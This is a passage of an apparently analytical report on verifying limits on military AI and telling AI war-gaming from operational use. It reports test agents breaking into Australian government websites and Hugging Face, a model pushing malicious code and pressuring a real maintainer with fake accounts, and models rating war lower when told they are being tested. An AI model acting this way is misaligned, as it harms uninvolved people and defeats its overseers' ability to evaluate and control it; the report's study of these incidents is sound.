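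Random inspection has a similar weakness. Aarne and Petrie propose examining one in every 1,000 new guarantee devices in detail. This would have about a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one compromised device if an attacker had compromised 1,000, but only a 1 per cent chance if the attacker had compromised ten.

Verification is therefore most advanced for claims about training, while assurances about simulation and testing concern how a model is used afterwards. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, suggest limiting the computing power behind military AI specifically. They suspect that more computing power in military systems is closely tied to specific dangers, but present this as a hypothesis for researchers to test. Such a limit could restrict what an army develops, but it would not reveal whether the army had moved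 a permitted model from a war game to a headquarters. An army might also avoid the limit by adopting a model that a civilian company had trained.

Baker and colleagues include restrictions on advanced models specialised for military purposes among their examples of rules that states might verify, but they acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications.

### A chip inside a weapon

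Aarne and Petrie consider whether guarantee processors could be installed in weapons as well as data centres. A drone's processor might prove that the drone needs a human decision before it attacks, or block any attack made without one. This could make an accidental clash less likely and give a rival some confidence that a drone being tested would not start shooting.

The state could still replace the chip when war came, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing such a swap "a very difficult problem". The sealed enclosure protects the processor from tampering, but it doesn't stop a mechanic from removing the whole unit and fitting an unrestricted one. The drone's designers could try to make it reject any other chip, but the rival would then have to confirm that the rest of the drone worked that way. Aarne and Petrie leave open how the rival could check this without learning too much about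 the weapon.

A drone might also stop sending signed records because its owner wanted to hide the drone's position. The rival could not tell whether this had happened or the chip had been swapped, and both would be most likely in a crisis. Aarne and Petrie think verification might still last if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind when the other stopped. A rival might notice preparations to change the chips in thousands of drones, because the work would take time and involve many people, but it would be less likely to notice a change to a handful.

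### The comparison with missile inspections

Fujimoto and Benz support arms control for military AI but think the tools for verifying it do not yet exist. They contrast AI with the missiles covered by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the longer-range SS-25. As the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains, American negotiators worried that an SS-25 launch canister might conceal an SS-20. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons. The Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors measure the neutrons from the canister. The inspectors compared the readings with benchmarks from a special inspection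 in the summer of 1989.

*Radiation detection in treaty verification* notes that no other verification provision in the treaty dealt with the nuclear parts of the weapons. The two sides later approved the detectors for inspections under the START and New START treaties, where they helped to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were so, according to Sandia Lab News, published by the American laboratory that designed them.

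Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent of a neutron reading, which independent experts can check against an objective standard. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models cannot yet produce evidence about a model's behaviour that all experts would accept. No existing method can establish whether an advanced model would make decisions that led to catastrophic escalation in a real war.

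Fujimoto and Benz take most of their lessons from nuclear arms control, but they also see a parallel between AI and the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. Biological research is spread across governments and private companies, and most of it has peaceful uses. Daley's example is a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. He adds that disputes over commercial secrets and export controls also helped to defeat the talks.

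This objection is strong against any treaty that depends on predicting what an AI system will do, but weaker against a limit on where a model may run. The neutron detectors identified a missile that the treaty banned regardless of its behaviour or its owner's intentions. A fingerprint can identify a model at least as precisely. Kimpson's sensor works in a similar way to the detectors and, like them, depends on honest benchmark recordings. The greater difficulty is that an army can copy a model in minutes and use the same one for a war game or a real campaign.

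Negotiators could make limits easier to verify by restricting where a model runs and what the war-gaming centre connects to, instead of what the model is used for. Inspectors would struggle to verify that a model "serves only for simulation". They would have a better chance of verifying a rule that certain headquarters may not run the model and that the war-gaming centre may have no outside connection. Such a rule would not cover an officer who carried the results out by hand, but inspectors could recognise a breach of it.

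Whether governments would accept the remaining doubt is a political question. Researchers writing in AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University in Sweden, found that the most durable verification systems arose when rivals could lose everything through undetected cheating and had no other way to detect it. Hidden military software fits the second condition well but is less certain to meet the first, because a rival that secretly used a war-gaming model to plan operations might gain only a modest advantage.

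In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. A treaty on military AI might similarly cover declared machines and leave out what officers do with the results. Anyone who believes only verified limits would then have to disregard a promise to keep those results out of real war plans.

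## Does AI kept to simulation or testing still affect operations?

The American record suggests that armed forces often don't keep war-game results separate from real plans, which makes a promise to do so harder to believe. When a crisis began in 2023, US commanders took software straight from exercises into real operations, and the Pentagon has since paid for a system that runs war games to improve real plans. The United States publishes much more about its military AI than China does, so the evidence covers the American side far better.

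### Project Maven and the "non-offensive" assurance

Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven in April 2017 to help analysts handle the large volume of drone video. His founding memorandum tied the project's first task to the campaign against Islamic State. By December, analysts in the Middle East were using its software to identify objects in footage from a small drone over the battlefield.

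The public learned in March 2018 that Google was working on the project. A company spokesperson said that the technology flagged images for people to review and was "for non-offensive uses only". Thousands of employees protested, and in June Google decided not to renew the contract.

Google ruled out using Maven's software for attacks, but it did not promise that the project was only an experiment or that the software would be kept out of operations. Work's memorandum had already assigned the software to a war. Even the assurance about attacks was open to dispute, because an analyst who spots a lorry with the software's help can pass its position to officers planning an air strike.

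The US military has acknowledged Maven's later role in targeting. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped to find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. According to Defense One, the system now generates targets, matches munitions to them and assesses the damage.

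An assurance is false if the use it rules out has already begun, but if that use begins later, the assurance was true when given and has since lapsed. The strikes of 2024 therefore cannot prove that Google lied in 2018. Google's promise covered its own software and ended with its contract, and other companies, notably Palantir, built the systems that followed. The Pentagon had not made the promise, so it had nothing to withdraw, and a foreign government that had relied on Google's words would not have been told that they no longer applied.

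In June 2018 Google published principles that ruled out work on weapons, but it dropped that commitment in February 2025. Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini model is now among the chatbots the Pentagon offers its staff.

### Experiments that build operational systems

Moore also said that Central Command's forces had practised with Maven in digital exercises for about a year before they began using it in real operations, after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Moore called the shift fairly seamless. Suppose that Washington had told Iran that September that the command was using these tools only in exercises. The statement might have been true then, but it would have stopped being true in the first crisis in which Iran needed to rely on it.

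Poor results in exercises can also keep a tool out of service. Central Command had tried software that recommended weapons and an order of attack, and Moore said that it frequently did worse than people. But this only delayed the use of AI for such work. Two years later, Maven's core functions included matching munitions to targets, though not necessarily with the same software.

The Global Information Dominance Experiments show that military AI work called an "experiment" may still affect operations. US Northern Command, which defends North America, began the series in December 2020. Its commander, General Glen VanHerck, told reporters in July 2021 that the third round had involved all 11 American combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. Algorithms searched for changes such as an unusual number of cars in a car park, which might give leaders days of warning instead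 of hours. VanHerck stressed that the information was already available from existing satellites, radars and other sensors.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office took over the series in 2023 and used it to develop a network linking commanders and sensors across the armed forces. In February 2024 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced that a first version of the network was "real and ready now". The officers in the experiments belonged to the headquarters that would use the network, so each round could both test the software and prepare its users for operations.

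Such an experiment can affect operations before anyone declares the software ready. If a program running on current sensor data showed a rival's missile units leaving their bases, the officer watching would be unlikely to ignore it just because it appeared during an experiment. VanHerck's account does not establish that this ever happened, but it explains why a rival might doubt that an experiment on real data would stay separate from real decisions.

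Thunderforge is designed to remove most of the separation between simulation and operations. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, announced the programme in March 2025 and chose Scale AI, an American company, to lead it. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, 2026) lists the programme's tasks as developing campaigns, generating courses of action, war-gaming and allocating resources. Its first users were to be the commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

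In ordinary military planning, a staff drafts several courses of action, plays each one out against an imagined enemy, compares the results and revises the best. If software drafts the options and plays them out, its simulations directly shape a real plan. A spokesman could truthfully say that the model only simulates battles, but a Chinese planner would be right not to be reassured. The published descriptions of Thunderforge explain its purpose, but they do not establish that any commander has adopted a plan it helped to write.

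Ordinary chatbots have spread through the military with even less separation between testing and operations. In March 2026, Euronews described the US military as still in a "trial phase" with them. That same month, the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's AI from military operations within six months, according to CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*. An internal memo suggested that the areas affected included nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. CBS News does not say what the software did there, which could have ranged from drafting a missile office's budget to helping aim missiles. Still, the six-month deadline suggests that some units depended on tools that were supposedly still on trial.

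### The thinner record in China and elsewhere

Published sources don't contain enough to write a comparable history of the Chinese virtual commander. The best Chinese sources describe what officers and engineers would like to build. Of the roughly 370 PLA Daily articles Takagi surveyed, 132 discussed military AI, and 40 of those pointed to decision-making as a use for it. Some writers thought AI could already help create, simulate and optimise operational plans. They treated these tasks as stages of one job, much as they are in Thunderforge.

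Patent applications are slightly stronger evidence, because someone has at least designed the system. Recorded Future (2025), an American intelligence company, found Chinese military patent applications for generative AI that would write intelligence products and process satellite images. In December 2024 a state-owned defence research institute proposed training a military language model on intelligence from spies, intercepted signals, imagery and other sources, to support every phase of intelligence work. Patent applications don't show which systems an army uses, since an institute may never build what it tries to patent and an army can field unpatented systems.

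China has no public counterpart to Moore's interview, which gave a date and a reason for moving software out of exercises. This evidence is too thin to show whether Chinese staffs have also used exercise software in operations, or whether the PLA separates the two more strictly than the Americans do. The PLA has had no recent war that would have prompted it to put such software into operational use, and some of its writers are openly wary of what AI would do in a war.

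Once one army has proved a system in combat, its allies can skip much of the trial period. NATO announced in April 2025 that its operational headquarters had bought a version of Maven and would start using it within 30 days. An ally's assurance that it is only testing such a system may therefore be out of date within a month.

### What language models do in war games

If planners use simulated results in real plans, any bias in the simulation can carry over into those plans. Researchers have mostly looked for a bias towards escalation. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put five language models in charge of fictional countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The most aggressive model was the only one not trained with human feedback,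 according to a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI, 2024). Those models are now several generations old.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave newer models a more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios ranged from a test of an alliance to a threat to a regime's survival, and 12 games had a deadline.

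On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention. Both models moved at the same time. Occasionally the game replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the model whose action had been replaced was told that this was an accident.

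At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game, and both did in 95 per cent of them. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its appearances, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Full strategic nuclear war happened only three times, twice because an accident escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to the highest option. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing.

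GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most between games with and without a deadline. It lost all four of its games against the other models when there was no deadline and seldom used nuclear weapons, but with a deadline it won six of eight and used them in every game. A military laboratory that had tested it only without deadlines could have reported in good faith that it was cautious, perhaps too cautious. Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time pressure. He also notes that each deadline came as part of a particular scenario, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

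League and Dawson (2026) expected the same result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* but did not get it. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They put two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, into a crisis over a disputed border and let AI players describe their own moves instead of choosing from a list. In the first version, the two sides demonstrated nuclear weapons but avoided war. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third, League and Dawson instructed Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

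League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. The results still suggest that their first two games really did differ from Payne's, in which, by their account and others', 95 per cent of games saw tactical nuclear use. At that rate, three games in a row without tactical nuclear use would occur about once in 8,000 attempts. The results don't show why the games differed, because League and Dawson left goals unspecified and dropped the list of moves at the same time, and they do not know which change mattered.

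They lean towards the view that the objective drives escalation more than the model does. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training data instead. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Training data drawn from these texts would contain many more examples of standing firm than of backing down. Both explanations could be partly right, since an instruction to win may make a model more likely to reproduce the escalatory patterns in its training data.

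The disagreement matters to planning staffs, who nearly always give a simulation an objective because they want to know how to achieve it. If League and Dawson are right, this normal way of using such a tool would be the one most likely to produce simulated nuclear escalation.

### What the games leave out

Panda and Reddie object to treating these games as evidence about human wars at all. In a traditional war game, people act under pressure and researchers then ask them why they acted as they did. When models play each other, researchers learn about models rather than people. League and Dawson accept the point but think the models deserve study in their own right, because people and machines may make decisions together in the future.

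Neither group has measured how people and models work together. Payne's games had no generals arguing with the model, no calls from allies and no real losses. An officer who reads that a simulated Red commander used nuclear weapons may dismiss the result as absurd, or may quietly add a missile-defence battery to the plan. Adding the battery would be an effect on operations, but these experiments could not detect it.

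Tests also cannot settle how a model would behave in service, because models respond differently when told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were, as a national leader, to start a war. He varied five facts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, and collected 12,800 answers. In half the cases, he added a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

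The average rating fell from about 21 to 7, and every model's average went down. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview dropped from 27 to almost zero. Without the extra sentence, the chance of success affected the ratings most in 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian victims had the largest effect in 12. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone, and both halves of his experiment were hypothetical. But if an army approved a model because of how it performed in an openly labelled test, the model might be more warlike in use than it was in the test.

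Models can also repeat history when they appear to be reasoning. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier. Running such a game a thousand times would make a planner more confident in the result without correcting the error.

Mark Riedl and Glenn Matlin argued in 2026 that war games played by language models should not inform policy without an auditable safety case. Both had contributed to an earlier paper on such games, *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for one stated use, with evidence for each step. It is auditable if someone outside the team can check those steps. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants and railways.

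The stated use of a game about a blockade of Taiwan might be to compare two ways of supplying the island. The evidence would have to identify the exact version of the model and show that the ranking of the two plans stayed the same when the wording, the deadline and the players' goals changed. The published games would have difficulty meeting the last requirement, because a single instruction to Red reversed League and Dawson's result. A case written for training officers would not cover the same game if a planning staff later used its results, because the stated use would have changed.

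The demand for a safety case makes more sense when an official wants to act on a war game's result than when the only question is whether to use AI in the game. A model can produce hundreds of polished and mutually consistent games that all contain the same error. League and Dawson say that AI should be judged against human play rather than perfection, which is fair when deciding whether to use it at all. Armies have learned from human war games for generations, usually after playing them once or twice with whoever was available, so requiring a safety case at that stage arguably holds software to a standard that people have never met.

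### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an incorrect intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The error came from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

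*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst with Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. The report looked like any other and went out to readers who had no obvious reason to doubt it.

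Armed US personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft had taken off when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and called off the interception. One of CNN's sources described the report as "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

The account rests on four anonymous people. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Retellings also differ on who discovered that AI had produced the report. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst at the special operations command, while the other two credit officials. If the discovery was made within the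 analyst's own command, the military's wider checks deserve less of the credit.

This was operational use from the beginning, since the analyst was working on real intelligence in wartime and nobody had called the chatbot a simulation. The case is still evidence of how a war game's output could affect operations. The chatbot had no connection to any ship or aircraft. Its answer reached them because people copied it into a document, and other people read the document and acted on it.

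A war-game result could spread the same way as an intelligence report, though probably less easily. An intelligence report concerns the current situation and may call for action within hours, whereas a war-game result concerns an imaginary battle, and most officers know to treat it with caution. The danger grows if someone rewrites the result as a staff paper with a heading such as "likely enemy response" and leaves out where it came from.

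The case also gives some support to human checks, because people stopped the operation before anyone boarded. But the aircraft were already in the air, and a Chinese officer watching them could not have known that a chatbot's mistake had sent them. One near miss also does not show how often such mistakes occur, and nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports circulated that spring or how many were right.

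The conditions that allowed the error existed in more than one office. CNN found that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies were using different AI tools under different safety rules, with no single standard for checking their output. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models at every level of classification. With that many users, a commander who sincerely promised to keep a model's results out of operations might have no way to enforce that promise.

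### What evidence would settle the question

For American programmes, an official investigation could answer much of this question. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to the records of the ship incident and of a strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform had reportedly relied on outdated maps. Investigators with that access could trace AI output from the screen to the order. If they did the same for Thunderforge and the Global Information Dominance Experiments, they could establish whether a simulated or experimental result had ever changed a real plan, and when.

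The most useful records would be successive drafts of a plan and a log of which AI results the planners had opened. If a staff moved a squadron the day after reading a war game that recommended the move, the game probably had some influence. If hundreds of results sat unread while the plan changed for other reasons, the simulations stayed separate from operations, whatever the software could do. Kekatos proposes monitors that check what an AI agent on a military staff is about to do and give an auditable reason whenever they block it. An army could keep similar records for war-game results, but they would not show when an officer remembered a result and used it without saying where the idea came from.

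An experiment could detect some of that hidden influence. Researchers might give 40 teams of officers the same planning problem and show half of them the results of an AI war game, secretly altered to favour the worse of two plans. If 12 of the 20 teams shown the results chose the worse plan, and only five of the other 20 did, the results would be shaping decisions even though the officers knew they came from a simulation. If the two groups chose alike, it would be easier to believe a state that says its planners treat such games as background reading.

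League and Dawson first want a different experiment, in which one fixed model runs through one scenario a few hundred times, varying only whether it has a set goal and whether it picks moves from a list. That would help explain why models escalate in games. A planning staff would also need to know whether its officers follow the model when it escalates, and finding that out requires a study with human participants.

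None of this would reveal much about the PLA, which is unlikely to admit investigators or publish its drafts. A dated Chinese account of a real headquarters changing a plan after a war game would be strong evidence that simulation and operations had not stayed separate there, but the lack of such an account would prove nothing either way.

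## Can an outsider tell a test from operational use?

Even if a state keeps its AI war games separate from its war plans, a rival will be reassured only if it can see this, and usually it can't, because the same software serves both uses. In 2026 several AI tests also reached real computers outside the laboratory, and in some cases even the owners did not find out for weeks or months.

### A theory of technology with two uses

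In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why states have managed to limit some weapons that have civilian counterparts but not others. They explain the difference with two variables, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use it. When military and civilian uses look alike, a state needs closer inspection to catch cheating. When a technology is widely used, inspectors will see much more than they came to check, so the host risks more by letting them in.

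Negotiators have the best chance of reaching an agreement when a technology has few uses and those uses are easy to tell apart, as with long-range missiles since the 1970s. Cyber weapons and drones fall in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where agreement is least likely because the technology is widespread and its uses look alike. Nuclear technology falls in between. The same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and an American official wrote in 1967 that what happens inside such plants was "usually impossible to determine without inspection". But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of a country's forces, so states could admit inspectors without exposing much else.

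How easily an outsider can tell one use of a technology from another depends on its physical features, how a state develops and deploys it, and how fast the state can convert it from one use to the other. Rockets show how much deployment can matter. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles shared boosters and launch sites, so Washington wanted to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the late 1960s missiles were going into hardened underground silos, while space rockets stayed at large, well-known launch centres. By 1971 American intelligence could easily tell missiles from space rockets, and the United States stopped demanding inspections in the arms talks that followed.

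The Space Shuttle caused the opposite problem. During talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the shuttle on the list of banned systems, because a craft that can meet a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans insisted they would not use it as a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check this. An assurance that a military AI system is used only for testing is a similar promise, because the same system could also be used in operations.

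Vaynman and Volpe examined 29 cases covering 24 technologies. The pattern fits their theory, but only two cases fall in the easiest group and five in the hardest. Those five produced one treaty, the unverified Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe set politics aside to isolate the effect of technology, so their theory is better at explaining why some agreements are hard to design than at predicting which ones states will sign.

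### Extending the theory to simulation and operational use

Vaynman and Volpe compare civilian with military uses, and they expect military AI to fall into the dead zone. They do not discuss the difference between simulation and operational use, which are both military, so applying their four attributes to that difference extends their argument.

Testing and operational use are almost impossible to tell apart on three of the attributes. A war-gaming program has no physical features that change when a commander starts to rely on it. It may also be developed in the same way as an operational system, since some American experiments have become fielded systems. Converting it to operational use can take minutes, whereas digging a missile silo takes months. The owner has much choice only over deployment, because an army can decide where the program runs, who works with it and what it connects to.

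Vaynman and Volpe's idea of integration fits war-gaming programs less neatly, because they have in mind technology with many uses in many places. A war-gaming program might run in a single room and still contain war plans, intelligence about the enemy and the habits of particular commanders, so even a small inspection could expose important secrets. An army could reduce that risk by using invented countries and a separate staff. Like a nuclear plant, the program would then be hard to judge from outside but isolated enough to inspect. It would also be much less useful for preparing for a real war.

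### What an observer might see

Foreign analysts can gather some evidence of how a state is using military AI by combining satellite images, intercepted messages, public documents and reports from spies, but the signs that are easiest to see tend to be the least informative.

| Sign | What it suggests | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sites: buildings, power lines, cooling equipment | How much computing power an army has, if the site is large | The same machines can run a game or a real campaign |
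| Data links: sensor feeds going in, orders coming out | Orders to units are strong evidence of operational use | Some simulations take live data, and some drills send orders to real crews |
| Staff: engineers or officers moving from a laboratory to a headquarters | The headquarters may be adopting the system | People change posts for many reasons |
| Exercises: commanders practising with the system | The army is learning to rely on it | Armies also try tools that they later reject |
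| Procurement: tenders and support contracts | What the army wants, and sometimes where it will go | Many prototypes are never fielded, and secret purchases leave no public tender |
| Published papers | Who built the system and why | They appear late and leave out operational details |

A sign is useful if it is much more common with one kind of use than with the other. Suppose the rival in the earlier example, which puts the chance of operational use at 30 per cent, learns that engineers from the laboratory are visiting a headquarters. If such visits happen with 80 per cent of operational systems and 60 per cent of the others, the estimate rises only to 36 per cent.

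Now suppose the rival's spies would detect orders passing from the system to military units in 20 per cent of operational cases, and in 2 per cent of other cases because of drills. If they detect such orders, the estimated probability of operational use rises to 81 per cent. If they find nothing, it falls only to 26 per cent, still far above the 14 per cent at which the rival goes on alert. Such intelligence can expose a false assurance but can seldom confirm a true one, because the spies would usually find nothing even if the system were operational.

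Analysts may also need months to piece together staff moves and contracts, and an accurate judgement in March could be out of date by April. If engineers stop publishing, it is hard to tell why. They may have moved on to secret operational work, or their project may have failed.

### OpenAI's models and the Australian government

A foreign government sometimes has direct evidence because the AI system has entered its computers. In June 2026, for example, models that the American company OpenAI was training and evaluating gained unauthorised access to Australian government websites.

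Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the main incident from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Then, between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States), it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

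The breaches also affected the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales and the health department of Victoria, according to Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. OpenAI did not yet know about any of the breaches. In July, during another test, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then began searching its records for similar incidents. By 12 August, 54 days after the Medicare breach, its security team had documented what had happened.

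OpenAI then waited another 29 days, later saying that it had wanted to investigate and give a full account. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff noticed the message about a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September.

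ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reports that Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern". According to the same article, OpenAI told New South Wales officials on 1 October that a model had also collected unpublished fire statistics from a state agency, apparently in June.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and again before a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the breaches accidental and promised to notify those affected immediately, even with partial information. Kwon also said the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. OpenAI has cut off live internet access in the research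 environments concerned, where models now see stored copies of web pages. It says its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff to review it urgently.

The government set up a task force and commissioned a review from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. It also criticised the government's procedures, which officials had designed for malicious attacks. Staff were unsure whether the incident was something new, so they were slow to consider what it meant beyond the damaged portal.

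On 10 November Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator and accepted all the review's recommendations. The planned standards would require companies to report quickly when a model acts against its developer's intentions, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The government had not yet set the penalties.

### What a rival could have concluded

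OpenAI is a company, and Australia is a friendly state that wants American AI firms to invest there. Nobody in the Australian government seems to have feared an American attack.

Suppose instead that a laboratory working for the US military had run the agent, and that the agent had entered Chinese government websites. Investigators in Beijing would find that a foreign program had collected health, crime and fire statistics within a few weeks. Someone might want those figures to answer questions about public spending, or to estimate how well hospitals and emergency services would cope with an attack. To settle which purpose the agent served, the investigators would need to see the question the laboratory had given it, which would be in the laboratory's own records.

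The traces would contain some signs of innocence. For example, OpenAI found no evidence that its model had deleted data or kept a way back in. But a spy on a first visit might also take a few files and leave. Odd behaviour might reveal that a machine was at work. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* reports that a review of the break-in found the AI had taken "paths no human would take". Beijing still would not know who had sent the machine or why, since an army can use AI agents for real operations too.

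CIR Magazine's *AI agent breach highlights cyber risk from advanced models* recounts that Hugging Face detected, contained and reported the intrusion itself, but it was OpenAI that then disclosed that the agent had come from a controlled test. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cyber agency, was describing the episode as testing by OpenAI. A friendly government could accept the company's explanation, but a rival would have to decide whether to believe an explanation from the party it suspected.

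An explanation that arrives 83 days after the event would be harder to judge, because it could be true or the owner could have spent those days preparing it. Asking promptly might not have helped either. If Beijing had asked in July whether an American test had touched its systems, the laboratory could have said no in good faith and been wrong.

Beijing would most probably have treated the breach as spying, which rival governments routinely tolerate without going to war. The risk of war would have been greater if investigators had found the traces during a confrontation over Taiwan, or if the agent had entered an air-defence network instead of a health portal.

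### A British government test that reached a real software project

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, ran into the same problem in July 2026 while testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was then its normal practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

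AISI (2026) reports that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The attempt caused no real-world harm, and the institute published an incident report on 4 August. If the project had been important to a rival state, that state's investigators might have correctly traced the attempt to a British government department but wrongly concluded that the department intended it as an attack.

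*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that the model's written reasoning can mislead an investigator about what the model was being used for. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. In the July incident, similar reasoning accompanied an attack on a real person. A rival shown such a record might think the reasoning was a poorly fabricated excuse.

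Developers can also wrongly believe that a test is sealed off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. The models gained access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records, but this search missed a set of relevant records. The fourth case, from January 2026, was not discovered until August. A later search of about 481 million records found no other cases as serious.

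So even an owner that keeps detailed records and wants to find its mistakes can take seven months to discover one. None of these incidents involved an army's war-gaming system. Military laboratories may isolate their machines better than companies do, but outsiders have no way of knowing.

### Section T of the Iran nuclear deal

Section T of the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six major powers is the closest legal precedent for controlling what a state simulates. Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work* explains that Iran promised not to design, develop, acquire or use computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices. Section T also restricted related equipment, such as certain systems for detonating explosives at several points at once, and had no expiry date.

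Anyone checking this promise or an assurance about military AI has to find out what a state is doing with software, although this promise forbids simulation and the assurance permits it.

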